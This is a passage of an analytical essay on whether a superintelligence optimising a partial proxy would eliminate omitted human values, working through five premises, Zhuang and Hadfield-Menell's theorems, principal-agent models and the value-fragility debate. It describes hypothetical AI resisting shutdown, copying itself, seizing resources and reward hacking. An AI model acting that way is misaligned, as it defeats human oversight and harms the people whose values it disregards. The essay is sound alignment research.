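# Would a superintelligence that optimises only some human values eliminate the rest?

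## The argument and its premises

AI safety researchers have long worried about goals that are nearly right. People care about many things, such as health, friendship, privacy, beauty and the survival of old customs, and any goal that engineers write into a machine will probably leave some of them out. This hardly matters if the machine is weak. But a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could reshape the world around its goal. According to a well-known argument, it would then eliminate whatever the goal left out, even without hostility, because it could serve its goal better by using the land, energy and matter involved for something else.

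### A cathedral on useful land

Suppose engineers build such an AI and tell it to make people as healthy and happy as possible, but forget to include beauty. The AI must then decide what to do with the land under a cathedral.

The AI counts the happiness that the cathedral gives some people. If that comes to 10 units a year, and a clinic on the same site would yield 12 units of health and happiness together, the AI builds the clinic. The townspeople might value the cathedral's beauty at a further 5 units, which would make the building worth 15 to them, but the AI doesn't count those 5 units.

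A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for more preferred states. A term is a part of a utility function that changes when a particular feature of the world changes. In the example, the AI's utility function has terms for health and happiness. Beauty is an omitted value, meaning something humans care about that has no term in the AI's utility function.

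The objective the AI pursues is a proxy for what people want. Proxies are also common outside AI. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. Neth uses "subset proxy" for a proxy that responds to some of the features people care about and ignores the others, as "health plus happiness" does. This report uses "tradeoff proxy" for one that responds to every feature people care about but trades them off at the wrong rates, as when someone adds up two goods that should be weighted differently.

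A resource is anything the AI can use, including land, matter, energy, time and computing power. The opportunity cost of using a resource one way is what the best alternative use would have yielded. For the AI, the opportunity cost of keeping the cathedral is the 12 units from the clinic. The floor of a feature is the lowest level it can reach, and some of the feature may remain at that level. For example, if the AI cannot spoil sunsets, or gains nothing by doing so, some beauty survives even if every cathedral is lost.

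### The five premises

The general argument concerns any value V.

1. The AI's utility function has no term for V.
2. The AI maximises its utility function, and no amount of utility is enough to satisfy it.
3. V uses resources that would raise the AI's utility if the AI put them to another use.
4. Nothing in the utility function supports V indirectly.
5. The AI controls the resources that V uses.

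Therefore V falls to its floor.

In the example, the AI controls the site (premise 5), and the site would produce more health and happiness as a clinic (premise 3). Beauty itself adds nothing to the AI's total (premise 1), and the happiness the cathedral causes is too small to make up the difference (premise 4). A world with the clinic therefore has a higher total than a world with the cathedral, and the AI picks the world with the higher total (premise 2). The AI then makes the same comparison for the next beautiful building, and for the hours a painter spends painting. If the premises hold in each case, the process stops only when no beauty remains whose resources would produce more health and happiness if used differently.

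Premise 1 is about what the AI pursues and leaves open what it knows. A superintelligence could understand architecture better than any historian and still not have beauty among its goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends the more general orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but adds that it can stand even if Hume was wrong. For example, an agent could have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

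Premise 2 has two parts, because an agent could maximise a goal that it can finish. An AI that wanted only to bring a thousand patients back to health might do so and then leave the cathedral alone. But a case from Bostrom suggests that it might keep using resources even after reaching its goal. He imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility, which is utility weighted by probability, will keep checking as long as doing so has no downside and no other action has higher expected utility.

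Premise 3 requires that resources used for V cannot also be used for the things the AI has terms for, which economists would recognise as rivalry. This is truer of some values than others. A cathedral takes up land that a clinic could use, but a nurse humming a tune on her rounds takes almost nothing away from other uses.

Premise 4 covers two kinds of support. V might have instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable only because it helps bring about something else. If beautiful wards sped recovery, for example, an AI that cared about health would build them. Or the AI might represent V indirectly, by caring that people get what they want, so that anyone who wanted a cathedral would give the AI a reason to keep it. Either kind of support has to be large enough to offset the opportunity cost. The cathedral in the example has 10 units of support, which is too little to save it, though 13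 would be enough.

Premise 5 is that the AI has enough power to control the resources that V depends on. An AI that only advises a town council lacks this control, because it can recommend the clinic but the council still owns the land. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a superintelligent singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition, which can therefore set policy for the whole world by itself. A singleton would control the resources V depends on along with everything else, but the argument does not require quite that much power.

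### Three conclusions

People who discuss this argument often conflate three claims: that the AI eliminates V, that the world as a whole becomes bad, and, more narrowly, that an AI that holds all the common and generally accepted human values still eliminates the niche or disapproved ones. The five premises support only the first claim.

Whether losing V makes the world bad depends on how much V mattered and what the AI produced in its place. Neth illustrates this with a small model of a world that has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and whose true value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, wherever it begins. If the world began with 3 units of each, its total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it began with 2 units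 of each, its total value rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the AI has eliminated beauty.

Whether that result is good depends on what it is compared with. The best mix that the resources allow is about 3.32 units of each, or roughly 6.64 in total, so even the improved world falls well short of what was possible. Someone who says that the AI makes the world bad should therefore say whether they mean worse than it was, worse than it could have been, or bad in some absolute sense. They also need a premise about value that the argument so far lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, offers a strong candidate in his essay "Value is Fragile", where he argues that a future missing just one important human value could lose nearly all its worth.

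The claim that niche values would be eliminated depends on premise 4 holding even for an AI that cares about nearly everything most people care about. The respected range is the set of human values that are common and generally accepted. If engineers gave the AI terms for all the values in that range and no others, premise 1 would be true of a taste for an obscure and widely mocked kind of fiction, for example. But the respected range includes kindness and personal freedom, and an AI with terms for those might leave people alone to read what they like. Two commenters in an online forum disagreed about whether premise 4 would hold for such an AI.

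Some of the three claims can also be true when others are false. An AI with a tradeoff proxy, such as one that gives beauty far too much weight and health far too little, could make the world terrible without eliminating any value. An AI could also eliminate every niche value and leave a world that most people would call excellent, though a minority of its inhabitants would be worse off.

### Where the argument comes from

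The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro contributed the most to the reasoning about resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, he warns that unless its builders design it very carefully, such a robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

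His argument for this result starts from utility functions. Suppose that someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will drive in circles, burning fuel only to end up where they started. Omohundro cites a theorem in economics that any agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is open to losses of this sort. An AI that can modify itself has a reason to remove such weaknesses, and so, he argues, it will tend towards maximising some utility function. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal that the function might contain. The chess robot's utility function has no term for anyone else's safety, so harm to other people does not count against a plan for getting more of these resources. A later page on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists ways in which a system might obtain resources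 that belong to others, from trade through manipulation and theft to murder.

Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He observed that most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

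Bostrom also explains why a superintelligence would not stop at a comfortable amount of resources. With mature technology, an agent can use basic matter and energy for nearly any purpose, including more computing power, backup systems and defences. Acquiring resources also takes little effort. An agent that can build a single spacecraft able to copy itself could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, provided that no one else lives there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better plans for the planet. But he adds that an agent without the necessary technology may find that expansion takes too many resources, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have already taken everything. He admits that nobody yet understands well how an agent would reason strategically if it were unsure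 whether it had powerful rivals.

Yudkowsky made the point that humans are matter too in what is probably the best-known sentence in the field. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote it in *Why We Need Friendly AI*: the AI neither loves you nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". They apply the remark to a machine whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Such a machine would want the resources that people live on, and it would recognise that people object, which gives it a further reason to deal with them.

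The machines in these examples play chess, prove theorems or make paperclips, and their goals include no human values. The cathedral case is more troubling in one respect, because its AI's goals include two of the things that matter most to people and it demolishes the building anyway. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this kind of case in a comment on *The Myth Of AI*, a discussion on Edge.org. Its opening essay dismissed fears of an AI takeover as mythology and attributed the danger of, for instance, a killer drone to its hardware. Russell replied that the concern was simply the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that may not match human values.

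Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He likens this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *Edge instantiation* illustrates the point with an AI that maximises the number of smiles in the world. The AI fits in the most smiles by making each one as small as possible, which produces a vast number of tiny faces that nobody had in mind. Better wording would not obviously help, because the problem comes from the search for the highest score and only partly from vagueness in the word "smile".

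Russell's claim is in one way broader than the argument about omitted values, because an extreme can be a maximum as well as a minimum. An AI that maximised crop yields and ignored clean rivers might drive pollution to its maximum. Competition for resources drives an omitted value to its minimum, because every resource taken from it goes to something in the AI's objective. Russell also hedges his claim with "often" and "may". Neth quotes his comment as the intuition behind a mathematical model of proxies, in which "often" becomes "always" under stated assumptions about costs and resources.

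## Why a maximiser leaves nothing for a value it has no term for

Neth examines a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, a person wants to improve the world but can act on it only through a powerful robot. The person cares about too many things to list, so the robot gets a partial list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what happens to the things left off the list.

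### The model

A state of the world is a set of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a minimum value.

Resources limit which states are possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this limit as a function C of the state, which one can read as the resources that state requires minus the resources available. A state is feasible, meaning the world could be that way, when C is zero or less. C is strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute requires more resources, and it is continuous, so the requirement never jumps.

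The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises whenever one of those J attributes rises. The robot changes the world gradually, always through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest that any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the robot, so it could run any algorithm and take any route through those states. Only the proxy connects it to what the person wants.

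Neth's world of happiness and beauty is the smallest case. L is 2, J is 1, and C is 2^x + 2^y − 20.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 applies when the world converges, meaning it gets closer and closer to one particular state. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world converges to a state in which some omitted attribute, say beauty, is still above its floor.

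1. Lower beauty by a small amount, keeping it above its floor. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on beauty.
2. The state now costs less, because C is strictly increasing in beauty. Part of the budget is free.
3. Spend what is free on a listed attribute, say happiness. Because C is continuous, happiness can rise by at least some small amount without breaking the budget.
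4. The proxy score goes up, because the proxy is strictly increasing in happiness.

The supposed final state therefore does not have the highest feasible score. Since the robot's score approaches that maximum, the world cannot have converged to that state.

In Neth's world, 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty use up the whole budget, since 16 + 4 = 20. Cutting beauty to 1.9 frees about 0.27 units of the budget, enough for about 0.024 more units of happiness. The world's true value falls from 6 to about 5.92, but the proxy score rises, so the AI has a reason to make the trade. The AI can make a similar trade at every level of beauty above zero, and any gain in happiness is reason enough, however much beauty is lost.

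Neth points out that the proof only requires the proxy to be strictly increasing. True utility can behave in any way, so the result covers anything that uses resources and has no term in the proxy, whether or not people value it. For example, an AI with no term for billboards, which many people dislike, would clear them away for the same reason that it clears away cathedrals.

### How the assumptions match the premises

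The restriction to J attributes represents Premise 1, that the AI's utility function has no term for V. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues have since used tradeoff proxies to study the case without this restriction, in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026).

Premise 2 assumes that the proxy is strictly increasing and that the robot approaches the highest feasible score. If an AI's only goal were to bring a thousand patients back to health, its proxy would stop rising at a thousand. Step 4 would then fail, and so would the proof.

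Premise 3, rivalry, is the assumption that C rises with every attribute. Stopping the nurse from humming on her rounds would free almost no resources to use at step 3. The crop-maximising AI raises river pollution even though it has no term for it. Pollution doesn't qualify as an attribute in the model, because attributes must use resources and extra pollution frees them. The theorem does apply to the cleanliness of the rivers, which falls to its floor.

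The form of C also builds premise 4 into the model. If beautiful wards sped recovery, adding some beauty could reduce the resources needed for a given level of health, and C would fall where the model requires it to rise. The model also doesn't allow for indirect representation, because the AI can set each attribute separately within the budget. If people's happiness depended on getting the cathedrals they wanted, the AI could not lower beauty without lowering happiness too.

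That freedom also amounts to premise 5, since a robot that can reach any feasible state controls all the resources there are.

None of the five premises corresponds to continuity, and this omission matters a little. If the AI could use land only for clinics, a flower bed on a plot too small for a clinic might survive, because step 3 would fail there. The gap is probably small for a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right that mature technology can turn basic matter to nearly any purpose, there will be little that an AI cannot use.

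### Convergence, speed and the total

The result requires that optimisation converges, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it may never settle on a finite state. If it doesn't, an omitted value could survive. Suppose the AI has 2 units of resources, each unit of beauty uses 1, and additional happiness needs so little that any amount of it, however large, uses less than 1 in total. The AI can then raise happiness for ever while keeping one unit of beauty. Cutting beauty would always free some resources, but the AI doesn't need to do so because its score grows without limit either way.

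This offers little hope for values that need land or energy, because the AI's own goal would have to take almost no resources to pursue. The AI might also fail to converge if several states tied for the highest score, since it could drift between them forever. That would give no protection, because steps 1 to 4 apply to each of those states and beauty is at its minimum in all of them.

Neth also stresses that the theorem describes only the long run, and that any estimate of speed would need further assumptions about the robot's route. In the model, beauty could vanish in an afternoon or over ten thousand years. It could even increase at first, since the robot may take any feasible route.

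Finally, the theorem covers only the omitted attributes and leaves open whether people are worse off overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". People who cared much more about health than about beauty might choose to spend the whole budget on health. A second theorem in the paper links overoptimisation to large losses of total utility, though Neth disputes whether its conditions are the right ones.

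### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos, articles or posts. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

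The floors need to be zero here because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls. A diversity of −3 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 3, so the constraint would no longer rise with every attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system begins with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.78 each, which uses almost exactly the whole budget. Suppose also that the proxy is the sum of its two attributes and that the AI raises them in step. The world then passes through these states:

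| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI raises true utility, from 17.6 to 20, the most the budget allows. Because of the squaring, each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last, so at the start giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough budget to add more than three times that amount of revenue. After true utility peaks, the AI gives up more than it gains at each step. In the last step of the table, it gives up one unit each of diversity and well-being to raise its proxy score by about 0.14.

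Both omitted attributes end at zero, but true utility falls by only about a fifth from its starting level, or a little under a third from its peak. Someone who watched only true utility would notice the problem late, because about 70 per cent of the original diversity and well-being has gone by the time true utility drops back to its starting level.

Choosing a different proxy would not have saved the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot every possible pair of attributes, and optimising any of these pairs eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Adding more attributes to the proxy helps total utility much more than it helps the attributes still left out. With three of the four attributes in the proxy, true utility ends at about 17.3, only slightly below where it started, but the fourth attribute still ends at zero.

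The squares and equal weights are assumptions, so the figure of one fifth is not a forecast for any real platform. The zeros are more robust because the theorem implies them for any constraint and proxy that meet its conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse remedies that change the set-up, such as a robot that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged.

### The economic precedent

Economists had made a similar argument thirty years earlier. A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent with several tasks, some easy to measure and others hard.

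Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to her geography students to improve her own performance rating.

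Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder remodelling a house. He divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things she can't measure, such as courtesy and care over details. Attention to either tires him equally. The homeowner can pay him a fixed wage alone or add a bonus for finishing on time. They assume that the job is worth nothing to her if he gives no attention to the things she can't measure.

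They prove that she should offer no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. With any bonus, an hour spent on finishing early earns him something, but an hour spent on courtesy earns him nothing. Both take the same effort, so he moves every hour to the measured task. This is the same reallocation as in the proof of Theorem 1, with hours in place of the general budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many jobs pay fixed wages even where employers can measure output. They report that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while the managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. On their account, managers with large sales bonuses would neglect the long-term value of restaurants they don't own. The pattern fits the theory, but it might have other explanations.

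This result, like Theorem 1, depends on rivalry. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. The builder's tasks are substitutes. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach students to think, those tasks would be complements, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding test scores would then be stronger. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the principal-agent tradition, uses the same distinction.

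### Where the analogy stops

The fixed wage works because the builder is a person. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he enjoys working up to a point, so he will work that much without a bonus. Since he does not care how he divides the time, he is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that human agents have utility functions of their own. An AI's goal comes from its designer, so an AI that maximises speed has no liking of its own for careful work.

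Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that engineers may need to reward a self-driving car's speed less strongly than they could, so that the much less reliable rewards for cooperative driving have some effect. This is sensible advice for values that already have a reward, but it doesn't help a value with no term, because Theorem 1 holds for any strictly increasing proxy, whatever weight it gives to speed.

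Human contracts also include terms that nobody writes down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot ignores the vase. A human worker paid by the box will walk around it, even if her contract has no term about vases. She might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, and these penalties act as implied terms of the contract. A reward function has no implied terms unless its designers find a way to supply them.

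Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also controls more than the builder does. The builder controls little beyond his own hours, so he can neglect the garden but cannot sell it to pay for a faster kitchen. The robot can make the equivalent trade because it reallocates all the world's resources.

The principal cannot always rewrite the incentives. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an AI splits a fixed capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. The firm's owner decides how much capacity to hand over but cannot change the AI's reward rule. Unlike the homeowner, who could drop the bonus, the firm's owner can protect what the rule leaves out only by delegating less.

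How much these differences matter depends on whether an AI shares any of the principal's concern for the unmeasured tasks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to an AI that pursues a blend of its evaluation score and what the principal wants. The evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality. They prove that the AI never puts more effort into the other dimensions than it should, and generally puts in less. But if the first small amount of effort on each dimension is valuable enough, every dimension gets some.

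Suppose an AI divides its effort between two equally important dimensions, only one of which counts towards its score, and quality in each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50–50. If the AI's objective is an equal blend of the score and the principal's wishes, it puts 20 per cent of its effort into the unscored dimension. If the score makes up nine tenths of the blend, that share falls to about 1 per cent. It reaches zero only when the score is the AI's whole objective, which is the case premise 1 describes.

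## Whether losing some values ruins the whole

Losing one value can make the world slightly worse, or it can make everything else in it worthless. Which happens depends on how separate values combine into the value of the whole, and none of the five premises covers that.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose people care equally about ten values, and the world has 100 units of resources to divide among them. An even split gives each value 10 units. If an AI takes control and its utility function includes only nine of the values, it moves the tenth value's share to the others. Those nine then get about 11.1 units each, and the tenth, which could be beauty, gets none.

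Perhaps each value contributes the square root of the resources it receives, and the contributions add up. Square roots are a simple way to represent diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less value than the one before: 10 units contribute 3.16, and 20 units only 4.47. Splitting 100 units evenly among ten values then gives the best possible total, 31.6. An AI that omits one value and splits the units evenly among the other nine produces a world worth 30.0, a loss of about 5 per cent. An AI that optimises only one of the ten values would do far more damage, but its world would still be worth 10, nearly a third of the best possible.

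Now suppose the values multiply. The even split is worth ten 10s multiplied together, or ten billion. The AI's world is worth nothing, because one of the factors is zero. It is also worth nothing if a world is only as good as its worst-served value.

| How values combine | No value omitted | One omitted | Nine omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of resources | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 31.6 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
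| Product | 10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The AI behaves in the same way in every row of a column. Only the standard for judging the result differs.

The product depends heavily on how low a value's floor is. If the AI can't push beauty below 1 unit, the other nine values get 11 units each, and the product falls to about 24 per cent of its original size. With a floor of 0.1 units, it falls to less than 3 per cent.

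A superintelligence might also bring far more resources into use than people do today, which could make up for omitted values if values add but not if they multiply. Suppose people currently use only 10 of the 100 units, one for each value. If we add square roots, the present world is worth 10. An AI whose objective includes nine of the values and that uses all 100 units raises this to 30, while an AI whose objective includes only one leaves it at 10. With a product, the present world is worth 1, and either AI reduces it to 0, however many resources it finds.

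### One missing dimension

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that leaving out certain human values would ruin the whole, even if the others were kept. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom, by which he means the human desire not to keep doing the same thing. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks this one. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. The experience might be the best moment anyone could have, but Yudkowsky still thinks a future made of nothing else would have lost its worth.

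In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind values the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. He also imagines the reverse, an AI that values everything people value except subjective experience. This AI makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether such an AI is possible, because consciousness still partly confuses him.

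Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in "Value is Fragile" that losing just one human value could destroy all value. He says this is true of more than one human value, but not of every one.

The essay itself offers rather little support. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias* and would take more than a day to summarise. He mostly sketches replies to people who expect a missing value to come back by itself. Some of them think that any intelligent mind would dislike repetition. He replies that the human kind of boredom is one particular product of evolution, and that most maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, then keep using the best option they had found. Others accuse him of being parochial about alien minds. He replies that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand,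 but that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that without that value, nothing will work to bring one about.

These replies defend the premises that the AI has no term for V and that nothing else in its utility function supports V. They don't address how values combine, so only the three examples support that step. The examples support it well for values that affect what other goods are worth, as variety, contact with reality and consciousness all do. Friendship that nobody experiences is arguably not worth much as friendship, so taking away consciousness spoils friendship along with everything else. The beauty of cathedrals doesn't seem to affect other goods in this way. A healthy and happy town with no beautiful buildings has lost something, but its health and happiness are still worth having. The examples make it plausible that a few omissions would be ruinous, but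 they give much less reason to think that a typical omission would be.

### Small errors under strong optimisation

Yudkowsky's examples each remove a whole value, but many readers have drawn a broader lesson from them. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises this lesson as the claim that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless or horrible outcomes. This thesis, known as value fragility, covers values that the AI has slightly distorted as well as values it lacks.

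Carlsmith asks whether anyone has a formal argument that losing some values ruins the whole. The closest he has seen concerns a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the law to trained AI systems. Developers give the system a proxy for what they intend, and training doesn't reliably implement even the proxy, so the system's behaviour differs from what they intend. Strong optimisation can turn this difference into a significant failure.

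Carlsmith discusses a variant called "extremal Goodhart", which explains why the strength of the optimisation matters. A weak optimiser considers a limited range of options, within which the true utility function and the slightly wrong one mostly rise and fall together. If the AI can only choose between ordinary town plans, a plan that scores well for health and happiness will probably be decent by most standards. A superintelligence searches a vastly larger space, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen, and in that space the two functions are no longer correlated. You should then expect the arrangement that scores highest on the wrong function to have about as much true utility as one picked at random, and most people would find a random arrangement of matter worthless.

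Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The ten-value world shows why this matters. Beauty ends at zero there, but the AI's final state is nothing like a random one, because the other nine values get more resources than people would have given them. That world would be worthless only if the AI's error also spoiled the other nine values, or if the values combined in such a way that a zero on one made the whole worthless.

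Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much, because it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living in experience machines that feed them pleasant illusions. On Yudkowsky's view, these friends hold values that would empty the future of value. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They can think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but if each had the power to rearrange the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would prefer it empty.

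People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or people's selfish desires might be easy to satisfy fully, leaving most resources for values they share. But he asks why an AI's desires couldn't be easy to satisfy too. He thinks a great many humans, given that much power, would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values would not lead to disaster even under strong optimisation, and the claim that value is fragile needs limits that nobody has worked out.

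### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects more directly. She notes that Yudkowsky's examples all remove a component of human value entirely. She thinks it is odd to call value "fragile" on that basis, because people usually use the word for things that break under small knocks. Human faces would be equally fragile by that standard, since a face with no nose doesn't look like a typical face. But systems trained on pictures of faces don't leave out noses, and almost none of the faces she looked at on a face-generating website were badly misshapen. She suggests that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than it did after deep learning.

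Grace adds that different people would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. She concedes that this could still be a large loss for someone whose own values would otherwise have shaped part of the future. She also asks for an example of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and questions whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

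Carlsmith agrees that Yudkowsky's examples are "pretty specific" ways of being slightly different, but he quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky extends the claim to small changes. Yudkowsky wrote that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by the resulting AI would fall off rapidly. This answers Grace only if training errors resemble random changes to a compact formula. Changing one byte of a program can make it do something unrelated, but a face generator makes a different kind of error, usually a small one.

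A better reply is that Grace's analogy shows a system can learn human concepts well, but not whether those concepts stay reliable when a system optimises for them. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser with a learned standard of faces would search for whatever scored highest on it. The result might look nothing like the training pictures, much as the AI that maximised smiles ended up with tiny ones. A standard that is accurate for ordinary cases might still be badly wrong at the top of its range, which is the problem extremal Goodhart describes.

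It is also unclear what counts as a "small" error. Grace acknowledges that an AI's values might safely differ a lot from ours in some respects, while any error in others would be catastrophic. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* formalises this problem by modelling alignment as a test that guarantees some degree of similarity between the AI's value function and ours, then studying when a catastrophic value function could still pass. The answer depends on how strict the test is and on what the true value function looks like. A test that measured the wrong kind of similarity could pass a disastrous AI whose values scored as similar to ours.

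Grace's objection is less reassuring about omitted values than it might seem, because she allows that this kind of deletion could be disastrous. She doubts that an AI trained on plenty of human examples would be missing a value in the first place, so her objection mainly challenges premise 1.

### A theorem about unlimited loss

The debate so far rests on examples and analogies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem left open whether people would be worse off overall, but their second gives a precise condition for large losses.

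They call optimisation u-costly if the limit of true utility is at most u whenever the robot's proxy score approaches its highest feasible level. If the proxy score keeps returning close to that level without settling there, true utility must keep falling back to about u or lower.

As before, C(s) ≤ 0 means that the state s is feasible. U is true utility, and b_k is the floor of an omitted attribute k. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two statements are equivalent:

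- For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that depends on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if b_k < B, then optimisation is u-costly.

A compact set here includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The set in the theorem contains the states that are both feasible and at least as good as u. If it is compact, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u, so gains elsewhere can't keep making up for ever-larger losses of one thing.

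The proof that compactness leads to loss reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states at least as good as u, there is one with the highest proxy score. If the floor on the omitted attribute is low enough, the robot can lower that attribute slightly from this state and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. The proxy score is then higher than that of any feasible state at least as good as u. Since the robot moves toward the highest proxy score among all feasible states, it must end up in a state worse than u.

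Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes. For each attribute, the utility gained from one more unit of resources must never rise as the attribute grows, and must approach zero. Each further unit of an attribute must also require at least some fixed, positive amount of resources.

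This is a kind of diminishing returns, which kept the damage small in the square-root example but makes it worse here. As the AI raises its listed attributes, each further gain is worth less to people, while what they lose from the omitted attribute is worth at least as much as before. In the square-root example, the losses were limited because resources could not fall below zero. If an attribute can keep falling, the losses keep growing.

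### Where the floor is

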